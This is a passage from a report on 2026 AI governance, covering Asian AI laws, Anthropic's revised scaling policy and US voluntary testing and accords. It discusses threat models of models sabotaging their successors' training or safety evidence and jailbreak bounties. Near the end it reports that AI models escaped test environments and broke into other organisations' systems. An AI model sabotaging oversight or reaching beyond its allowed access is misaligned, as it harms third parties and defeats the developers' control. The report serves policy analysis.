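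The criticism is fair for now, and the law will still be mild when the grace period ends. The ministry will usually order a company to correct a violation first. If the company still doesn't comply, the fine is at most 30 million won, or about $20,000, according to Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation*. A developer would lose the same amount by leaving 20,000 chips idle for half an hour, at $2 an hour each.

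However, the act does apply to foreign companies. Large ones, including OpenAI and Google, must appoint a representative in South Korea, as The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reported while the ministry was preparing the decree. The ministry then has someone in the country to answer questions and receive orders. A public order to correct a safety failure could matter more than the fine to a company that wants to keep selling to Korean businesses and government bodies.

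### Picking Korea's national models

The same ministry is funding models that could compete with foreign ones. In August 2025 it chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, to build national foundation models, with a target of at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. The ministry provides chips, data and help with hiring. It planned to evaluate the teams about every six months and eliminate some in stages.

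In January 2026, the South Korean government eliminated the Naver Cloud and NC AI teams. It found that Naver's model was not independent enough because it used a trained component from Alibaba's Qwen. The AI Basic Act took effect a week later with its fines on hold, so South Korea had a firm test of whether a model was Korean before it had an enforceable test of whether a frontier model was safe.

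The national models also start far below the safety threshold. Upstage's Solar Open, one of the first, has 102 billion parameters but uses about 12 billion of them for each token. Training it on 19.7 trillion tokens took roughly 6 × (1.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.97 × 10¹³) = 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, about a seventieth of the Korean threshold. The high-performance rules therefore do not apply to the national teams' models at this size. If a team scales its model up to the frontier, the ministry will have to regulate a model it funded.

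### Japan relies on guidance

Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, mainly encourages AI research and use. It sets no compute threshold and contains no fines. Companies have a duty to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate when AI violates people's rights, then offer guidance or advice. A developer that ignores the advice faces no penalty under the act, though other Japanese laws, such as those on privacy and copyright, still apply.

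The act created an AI Strategy Headquarters, made up of the whole Cabinet under the prime minister. In December 2025, the Cabinet adopted the basic plan that the act requires. The plan aims to make Japan the world's easiest country in which to develop and use AI. It covers wider use of AI, stronger domestic development and work on trustworthiness. It also supports the Japan AI Safety Institute, which opened in February 2024. The institute writes guides to evaluation and red-teaming but does not license models.

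Japan's safety target is mostly a set of good practices. Under national guidelines, developers should assess risks, protect their systems and be open about them, but they can choose their own methods. The guidelines follow the code of conduct that Japan promoted in 2023 as chair of the G7. Under that code, some large developers also publish answers to a common set of questions about their risk management, which lets outsiders compare them. Neither the guidelines nor the code sets a level of danger at which a company must stop.

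The Japanese government has more concrete ambitions for domestic models. Since 2024, the economy ministry's GENIAC programme has subsidised computing power for Japanese developers. In late 2025, Japanese media reported a plan to support a new national effort with about 1 trillion yen over five years. Supporters want models that handle Japanese well and that factories and government offices can use without depending on a foreign supplier.

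A law without penalties may suit Japan. The country has been slow to adopt AI, and officials can revise guidance in months, while a statute could take years. Japanese companies also tend to take official advice seriously. American and Chinese developers with few staff in Tokyo have less reason to do so, and their models carry most of the frontier risk.

### India puts existing law first

In March 2024, India's IT ministry advised large platforms to get government approval before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. Start-ups and investors objected, and the ministry dropped the approval requirement two weeks later.

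India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 list "innovation over restraint" as one of seven principles, meaning that responsible innovation should come before caution when other things are equal. The guidelines say that India does not need a separate AI law at this stage, and they rely on existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumer rights and crime. They propose a national database of AI incidents, a risk assessment method suited to Indian conditions, and voluntary commitments by companies.

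Under this approach, regulators usually act in response to a harm or illegal content, not a model's abilities. Since February 2026, India's rules have required platforms to label realistic AI-generated material and to remove unlawful content within three hours of an official order. But no Indian rule requires developers to test whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon.

The IndiaAI Safety Institute, announced in January 2025, could supply some of that expertise. It is a network of universities and other research bodies, with projects on problems such as bias and deepfakes. The guidelines give it an advisory role alongside a governance group of senior officials and a committee of experts. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists Britain, Japan and South Korea as members of the international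 testing network, but not India. India therefore had less of a part in shaping the international network's first guidance on best practice, completed in July 2026.

The IndiaAI Mission has much more money for building models than for evaluating them. The government approved it in March 2024 with a budget of about 10,372 crore rupees ($1.25 billion) for computing power, data, start-ups, training and safety. Selected developers can use advanced chips at a subsidised price. One such developer, Sarvam AI, released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in February 2026.

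Sarvam's original allocation was 4,096 chips for six months. Running continuously at the speed in the European Commission's worked example, those chips could perform about 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold but less than a third of South Korea's. India is paying for models that work in its many languages and cost little to run, and these don't have to be at the frontier to succeed.

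### What a smaller market can demand

A country without leading AI developers can still get foreign companies to change their products. xAI's chatbot Grok had been producing sexualised images of real people on the social network X. In January 2026, India's IT ministry gave X 72 hours to act, Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation, Japan's government asked for improvements, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. Within weeks of the first complaints, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

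But the governments were asking for something easy to do. A company can filter a chatbot's output without retraining the model, and anyone could see the harm. By contrast, limits on dangerous capabilities could require a developer to delay or redesign a model for every market, based on test results that the public cannot see.

The cost of a country's demand matters because a developer can withhold its model there. Suppose a developer earns £400 million a year in each of four countries. If one of them demands reports that cost £20 million, the developer will probably comply. If it demands a change in training that costs £1 billion, the developer would lose less by withholding the model there. But if all four countries make the same demand and accept the same evidence, the developer would have to give up £1.6 billion to avoid the £1 billion cost.

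The four countries have not made such a demand together. South Korea requires risk management for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, Japan and India rely on guidance, and Britain tests models with their developers' consent. When India hosted the international AI summit in February 2026, it obtained voluntary promises from leading developers, including a promise to do more testing in different languages. Such testing could improve models for Indian users, but it does not limit how dangerous a model may be.

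Britain has the best chance of influencing how developers build models, because its institute can tell them about weaknesses they have missed. Companies have their own reasons to fix weaknesses that outside experts find before release. The institute is also examining the monitors that developers use to watch AI agents inside their companies, so its advice can affect systems that no customer has seen. Its influence lasts only while developers want its advice and the US government lets them take it.

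A modest law could make that influence more secure. Britain could require developers selling frontier models there to give the institute the risk assessments they already send to the EU's AI Office, which would add little cost. South Korea could do the same through the local representatives and ministry it already has. Both countries would learn what limit on danger each developer had chosen, without setting their own, and could object before their hospitals and power companies came to depend on the model.

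## February to October 2026: Anthropic gives up its pause rule for public goals

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy: not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It had repeated that promise as late as May 2025. The policy made some allowance for reckless rivals, but otherwise required Anthropic to wait until the safeguards were ready.

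In Version 3.0, Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards but stopped using AI Safety Levels to plan for future models. For each dangerous capability it lists, Anthropic now gives both a plan that it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do and a recommendation for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It also introduced a public list of safety goals, regular risk reports and some promises that depend on what competitors do.

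### The reasons for the change

Anthropic thought the old policy had partly worked. Its staff had built better filters against weapons requests because they needed to meet ASL-3, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. But Anthropic had also hoped that a model reaching a threshold would produce evidence clear enough to persuade other companies and governments to act, and this mostly hadn't happened.

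Biology was the main example, since Anthropic could not show whether the risk was low or high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in. Meanwhile, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

Anthropic also doubted that one company could build the safeguards that later levels would need. It cited RAND's judgement that the top security level, SL5, was not yet possible. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

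Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, appears to be the latest as of early December. The revisions changed two thresholds and the rules on outside review, but did not restore the pause rule.

### Four thresholds with two standards

The table summarises the thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every frontier developer |
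|---|---|---|
| **Known chemical or biological weapons:** the model significantly helps people with basic technical training | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| **Novel chemical or biological weapons:** the model can replace scarce experts | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting the threat | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security close to RAND's SL4 |
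| **Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings:** the model could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on the model's abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Make a strong argument that the model will not carry out such sabotage |
| **Automated research:** AI replaces Anthropic's researchers or doubles the pace of AI progress | Complete ambitious security projects, monitor all critical development work, test alignment and publish risk reports with outside review | Make a strong argument that neither state-backed attackers, insiders nor the model itself will cause a catastrophe |

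The two standards are close for known weapons, where Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation continuously. They differ most for automated research, the threshold where Anthropic's promises are weakest and a failure could do the most damage. Anthropic recommends controls there that even a company's chief executive could not get around, but says it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of such advanced AI.

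The threshold for misaligned systems mainly concerns models that work inside AI companies. Such a model could interfere with its successor's training, or with the evidence its developer uses to judge whether it is safe. At first, the developer might only have to show that the model lacks the skill to do this unnoticed. Later, the developer would probably need to restrict the model's access, review its code and show that it has no tendency to deceive.

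Anthropic changed the threshold for novel weapons in May. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" attackers in February, but now covers models that "functionally substitute" for rare expertise. According to the article, Anthropic said in its August risk report that its models might significantly help relevant attackers but did not meet the new threshold.

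The new test is based on a hypothetical team with millions of dollars and recent graduates of leading doctoral programmes. A model reaches the threshold if it lets the team design and use a new weapon without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists, whom the team would have needed with only the AI models of 2023. So a model that halves the team's work might stay below the threshold if the team still needs the specialist.

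In another respect the new wording is stricter, because it includes weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, while the February threshold concerned far more destructive ones. Anthropic said the revision fitted the threat of concern better, which may be true. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether its models would have crossed the old threshold, and Anthropic redefined the threshold three months before announcing that it had not reached it, which is awkward.

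### What counts as doubled progress

A model reaches the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Otherwise, the threshold depends on whether AI progress has doubled in speed and whether automation plausibly explains much of the increase.

Anthropic gives an example in which a normal year brings three times as much compute and makes training methods three times as efficient. Together these produce a 9-fold "effective scale-up":

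3 × 3 = 9

Doubling the rate compresses two years' growth into one. Because the second year multiplies what the first achieved, the result is 81-fold growth, not 18-fold:

9 × 9 = 81

This requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity. If compute still grows threefold in the year, better methods must supply the remaining factor of 27 (81 ÷ 3), which is three normal years of improvement in methods (3 × 3 × 3). If researchers made two years of such improvement in one, total progress would be 27-fold (3 × 9), or one and a half times the normal rate.

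The normal rate is hard to define. Version 3.0 used the rate of progress from 2018 to 2024. Anthropic now requires progress to be twice as fast as it would otherwise expect, and twice as fast as the best rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI.

In July, Anthropic clarified that steady progress would not count even if it would be far slower without AI. For example, compute might grow only 1.5-fold in a year while AI tools helped researchers make training methods six times as efficient. Total progress would still be 9-fold, so the threshold would not apply.

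Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and a steady trend might simply continue. That is a sensible use of a measure of speed. The measure would miss the risk of sabotage by AI systems doing much of the research, but the threshold for misaligned systems covers that risk. Anthropic admits that the automated-research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

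### Public goals and public grades

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is Anthropic's list of dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. The company publishes a log of which goals it has achieved, postponed or abandoned. The goals are not binding, and missing one does not oblige Anthropic to delay a model. If it fails to meet a goal, it promises only to try not to weaken the goal for that reason.

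Anthropic runs "bug bounties", which pay outsiders to find jailbreaks that get past its filters against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Previous goals* lists a February 2026 goal to have, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks that matched or exceeded the combined abilities of all its bounty participants. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. It would grade itself in a report on whether its own findings, taken together, were more substantial than the participants'.

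Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with bounties that ran from April to September. The comparison covered 24 pairs, each matching one of eight questions with one of three generations of filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and equalled it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties took weeks or months. Anthropic recorded the goal as complete on 6 October, almost three months early, and removed it from the Roadmap.

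This was a good goal because Anthropic had fixed a deadline and a comparison in advance, and the system might have lost. But comparing the best submissions does not show how many different weaknesses each side found, and a developer has to fix all of them. Anthropic also ran the test and judged the result itself. If its system can beat the bounty participants in two days, an attacker's similar system might too, so the safety benefit depends on how fast Anthropic repairs the filters.

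Anthropic's other grades are less clear. It finished an internal report on how long to keep customers' data, which could help it detect misuse, but then set no new goal for this. It postponed a deadline for studying extreme security from May to September so that staff could work on more immediate improvements. In October it said it had "broadly achieved" that goal, although its prototype had not focused on the physical security in the original plan.

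Anthropic retired another goal, on making its models follow their published constitution, 18 days after the target date. It had met much of the goal, but had tested its own alignment arguments less extensively than it intended. A planned check of training data had found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic no longer ran the check routinely.

Few developers publish this information in as much detail as Anthropic does. But the company decides which goals to set, how to grade them and when to replace them. A binding rule would have forced it to finish the work or hold back a model.

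The Roadmap also includes goals for lobbying. One was to give policymakers a plan, and Anthropic counted its June 2026 *Advanced AI Framework* as fulfilling it. In the framework, Anthropic (2026) asks governments to require developers of the most capable models to test for catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators and disclose incidents. In October, Anthropic added goals to publish proposals by 15 December on evaluators working inside AI companies, and by 15 January 2027 on the pace of AI development.

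### The risk reports

Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a risk report on its public models and on any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Each report describes the situation as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days if it finds that a new internal model poses much greater such risks than any model it has already analysed.

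The report has to estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic can argue that its models add little to the risk that rivals already pose, but it also has to acknowledge the total risk.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping to cause a catastrophe, but nine-tenths of that risk would exist anyway because of rivals' models. The model then adds a risk of 1 in 10,000. Under the old policy, Anthropic normally had to reduce the total risk to an acceptable level. It may now use the added risk to justify going ahead. If it does, it must compare its safeguards with those of competitors, describe the benefits of continuing and explain what it has done to encourage regulation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve a report. If the comparison with rivals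 plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too.

Outside review is compulsory only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete text and can publish their criticisms, apart from confidential details. Since April, the Trust has been able to request a review in other cases and must approve the choice of reviewers.

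Anthropic's first risk report, published in February, found a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that Anthropic's models had become too good for most of its autonomy tests, so the finding relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the sample was so small and because AI might greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

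METR found that Anthropic's argument was weak, which a developer grading itself might have missed. This criticism is useful even without proof that the risk was high. But the policy gives a reviewer no power to stop a model, so a bad review can only embarrass Anthropic.

### Benefits and risks in August

The second report came out on 14 August and described the position as of 15 July. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It later explained in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that the disclosure of incidents in its cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, and METR's tests of Fable 5.1 were consistent with that.

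The August report also revealed an unreleased model, Model 2, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes as more capable than Claude Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic had no plans to offer it to the public. Anthropic judged that Model 2 had not crossed the threshold for automated research, but was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. By then, Claude wrote a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products. The company thought this had made its research significantly faster, though not twice as fast.

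Model 2 shows how weighing benefits and risks can work. If Anthropic keeps a model inside the company, its researchers can still use it, while criminals have no access to it through a public product. But according to the policy, the danger of sabotage is greatest inside an AI company, and Anthropic had just rated that risk higher. Keeping the model internal therefore reduces the risk of criminal misuse much more than the risk of sabotage.

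The policy does not specify how much benefit would justify moving from "very low" risk to "low", or what rating would require Anthropic to stop. Readers who accept every fact in the report could therefore still disagree about whether Anthropic should continue. The 2023 pause rule was meant to settle such disagreements in advance.

The reports do reveal failures. The Next Web's coverage of the August report described eleven months in which Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off in 133 million contractor chats. The Trust had not asked for an outside review of the report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for covering both its total and its added risk, but thought the Trust should at least request a review next time.

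### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning models that have crossed the threshold for automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will very soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
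| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with a highly capable model, now or soon, has contained the risk | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

These rules do not require Anthropic to delay in a close race if any competitor lacks strong safeguards. For example, if Anthropic and two rivals all had highly capable models, Anthropic would have to match the rivals' safeguards if both had strong ones, but would have no duty to delay if only one did. Even if Anthropic had a lead, its pause might be short, because the duty to delay ends once Anthropic thinks its rivals have nearly caught up.

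OpenAI's competitor clause lets OpenAI weaken existing safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model, whereas Anthropic's promises describe when it must do more than its basic plan. OpenAI's slowdown in August did not oblige Anthropic to slow down too, because Anthropic had concluded that none of its models were highly capable in this sense. An analyst told Axios that if Anthropic did not also pause, it would probably be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work).

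### The argument over the broken promise

Anthropic defends the change mainly with a collective-action argument, that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the best models or influence other developers. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

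The argument works only if the careful company lowers its rivals' risk by more than the risk it adds. Suppose its rivals would together create a 10 percent chance of catastrophe without it, and its own models add 1 percentage point. If its research and example lower the rivals' risk to 8 percent, the total is 9 percent and continuing makes the world safer. If they lower it only to 9.5 percent, the total is 10.5 percent and the company should stop. Nobody knows the real numbers. The company making the estimate also earns money by continuing, and its progress may push its rivals to go faster.

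In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. He also thinks the new policy contains almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. He writes that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety, but that Anthropic itself decides "what is a good argument."

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, supports the factual part of this charge. It confirms that Anthropic originally committed to pause if its safeguards were not ready. It also credits frameworks like Anthropic's with laying a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. The promise therefore mattered outside the company, and legislators could reasonably have taken it to show what a responsible developer was willing to do.

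Anthropic replies that it always intended the policy to be revised over time. The original text did allow the board to change it after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic changed it before reaching the levels where it expected the old rule to become unworkable. Since April, the policy has stated that Anthropic remains free to pause in any circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. On the complaint about good arguments, Anthropic agrees that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a sound assessment. It thinks outside bodies should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate.

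These replies show that Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy, but they do not answer the complaint about reliance. A promise to pause is most valuable when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, so outsiders gain little assurance from a promise the company can withdraw when it sees that loss coming. Being free to pause is no substitute for a binding promise, since every company already has that freedom.

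The case for some change is still strong, because the old rule might have made Anthropic pause for years if a model fell in Karnofsky's "grey zone". But the fear of reckless rivals does not by itself explain why Anthropic removed the whole rule, because earlier versions already had exceptions for that case.

Anthropic could have kept part of the promise with a narrower rule, such as pausing for a fixed period at the threshold for automated research and continuing only if the Trust approved. The current policy requires the Trust's approval of a risk report only if the comparison with rivals plays a major part in Anthropic's case for going ahead.

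## April to September 2026: the US government turns to voluntary testing and audits

Anthropic dropped its pause rule partly because governments had turned towards competitiveness. In the United States, that turn came with Donald Trump's second term. He revoked Executive Order 14110 and, on 23 January 2025, signed a replacement that made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The replacement set no thresholds and gave developers no duties.

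The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the policies that followed, among them a July 2025 AI Action Plan that called for removing "onerous" regulations and the December order against state AI laws. In September 2026, Vice President JD Vance still preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Nextgov's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). The government continued to test models, but only with their developers' consent.

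### The standards centre

The Biden administration had set up an AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the institute test their models before release. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, saying that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards".

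After it was renamed, the centre still tested whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and it still could not require developers to submit models. But Lutnick also asked it to assess foreign rivals' models and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In September 2025, the centre reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. The weakness was real, and publicising it also helped American companies that compete with DeepSeek.

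In May 2026, the centre announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to the newsletter Superintelligence. On the same day, Microsoft signed a deliberately broader agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute.

The centre has since changed its name again. On 29 September, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The change in terminology does not affect what anyone may test. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported in December that agencies had followed the order unevenly.

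### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, these organisations could use the model to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had anything similar. NHS England, which runs England's public health service and was not in the programme, prepared to restrict access to hundreds of its public code repositories and cited Mythos as a reason, Superintelligence reported.

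In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence and found that Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. At their earlier rate of improvement, models would have reached that level around November. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better in practice at finding flaws. Defenders can fix the flaws they find in their own software, so they benefit less from a model that is better at exploiting flaws than at finding them.

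Anthropic made the decision alone, and it also decided alone when to offer similar abilities more widely. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), it announced a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The US government had no agreed procedure for examining such a model before companies and the public got it. By May, the White House was drafting an order to create such a procedure.

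### What the June order covers

Trump was due to sign a draft of the order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI czar, David Sacks, raised concerns. He said that day that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI, according to *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026). BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, describes the final order as a scaled-back version. The early-access period shrank from 90 days to 30.

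He signed the shorter version on 2 June. The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests for hacking ability, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". In the same period, they had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could submit models.

| Body | Role under the order |
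|---|---|
| Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Develop the tests and design the framework |
| Director of the NSA | Decides which models are covered |
| National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the director of CISA | Advise on that decision |
| NIST, through the Commerce Department | Advises on the design of the tests and framework |

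The NSA is an intelligence agency that breaks into foreign computer systems and protects American ones, so it knows a great deal about hacking. NIST, the parent agency of the standards centre, has only an advisory role, although the centre had the testing agreements. Choosing the NSA fits a threshold that depends only on cyber capability. The order would not cover a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. Developers might still show such a model to the standards centre under their separate agreements.

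A developer that takes part can ask whether its unfinished model is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run essential services. The developer could also offer five days, or none. It can work with officials to choose the partners. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the 30 days are counted back from this limited release, which often comes shortly before the public one. If a developer planned to give a power company access on 1 October and the public access on 1 November, the government's access could start on 1 September.

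Thirty days is enough for a narrow examination. OpenAI took 25 days to confirm its suspicion about Astra's hacking ability, even though it knew the model and had full access. Government testers starting with an unfamiliar model would have little time left to check whether the developer's fixes worked.

The order gives officials no power to block a release, whatever they find. It states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The British institute similarly lacks the power to block a release, although its tests cover more kinds of danger.

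Developers could still feel some pressure to take part. Tech Times suggests that cooperation could help them win business from banks, hospitals and federal agencies. But the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) warns that a covered model is a strong candidate for export controls, which the order does not mention. A developer might therefore hesitate to ask for a designation that could later limit its foreign sales.

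Much of the order concerns cyber defence. It creates a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. It also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The attorney general must prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

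### Models that left their tests

By September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. Like these, most of the summer's incidents did not involve a criminal using AI.

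The June order fits these cases poorly. Its early-access period comes near the end of development, but a model can escape from a test months before its developer plans to show it to anyone. The order's instruction to prosecute targets people who use AI to break into computer systems. American hacking law generally requires intent, so prosecutors would probably struggle to charge a developer whose model broke into a system nobody had told it to attack.

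The incidents show that companies will sometimes report their own failures. But a government that relies on such reports learns of a problem only after the developer has noticed it and decided to disclose it.

### The framework that stayed private

The agencies finished their framework by the 1 August deadline. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, says the tests measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and notes that they came weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies. An official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

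Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the tests and thresholds were classified. The framework itself was unclassified, but the White House would not publish it, name the companies that had seen it or say when they would start to use it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose models the government would test, had reviewed a draft, while smaller competitors and the public had not seen it.

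Some of the contents leaked. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), drawing partly on Axios, reported that models would stay in high-security environments during the 30-day review, with detailed logs of who used them. The developer's own employees would have only limited access. If the final text includes this limit, it is the most demanding part of the scheme. Developers use their newest models to write code and do research, so a month of limited access would slow their work. The limit would also reduce the chance of sabotage by a model working inside the company, a danger that a review aimed only at public release would not address.

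Fortune also found that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model or what would happen if they did. Some feared that customers would see closed models as "government-approved" and avoid theirs. Excluding open-weight models would also be a mistake for safety, because testing before release matters most when nobody can withdraw the model afterwards.

The White House does not appear to have published the framework since August. American agencies were evidently reviewing models by September, when their reviews delayed Britain's access to new ones. But the public does not know how many models the agencies have examined, how long the reviews took or whether any developer changed a model as a result.

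### The accord of 29 September

Trump met the heads of leading AI companies at the White House on 29 September and signed a voluntary agreement with six of the companies: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. People call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, though its title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Microsoft and Amazon, which both have safety frameworks, did not sign.

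Free Press Journal's *Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company should set up.

| Layer | What the accord asks for | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Which results are too dangerous |
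| Internal checking team | Make sure that the controls work as intended and that staff fix any problems | How far the team is independent of the people who release models |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work as intended | Whom to hire, what they may see and whether to publish their findings |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the other layers, receive their reports and ensure that the company fixes problems | Whether the committee can stop a release |

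The first layer goes further than the June order because it applies during training and covers biological and chemical threats as well as hacking. The summer's incidents showed that a model can do harm while it is still being trained. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and they accepted that laws or regulations may eventually make sense.

But the accord sets no risk tolerance. The internal team and the outside auditor both check whether controls work "as intended", and the company decides what each control is intended to achieve. If a company designs a filter to stop 90 percent of dangerous hacking requests and the auditor finds that it stops 91 percent, the filter passes, even though 900 of every 10,000 such requests still get through. The auditor has no basis under the accord for calling that too many.

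Several layers of review help most when they can catch different mistakes. If the internal team, the auditor and the board committee each independently caught 80 percent of faults, only 1 in 125 would get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). The real figure would be worse, because the committee relies on what the other two report. If the company never thought to monitor for a certain danger, all three could approve the controls without anyone looking for it.

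The accord also sets no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", but safety advocates replied that this is not the same as enforceable (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

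Within days, Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). As with the NSA's role in June, Trump gave the lead to an intelligence official.

### The case for speed and self-policing

The administration argues that American companies lead the world in AI and that the government should help them stay ahead. The White House fact sheet says the aim is to get "the best and safest tech" into use rapidly, including for defence against cyberattacks.

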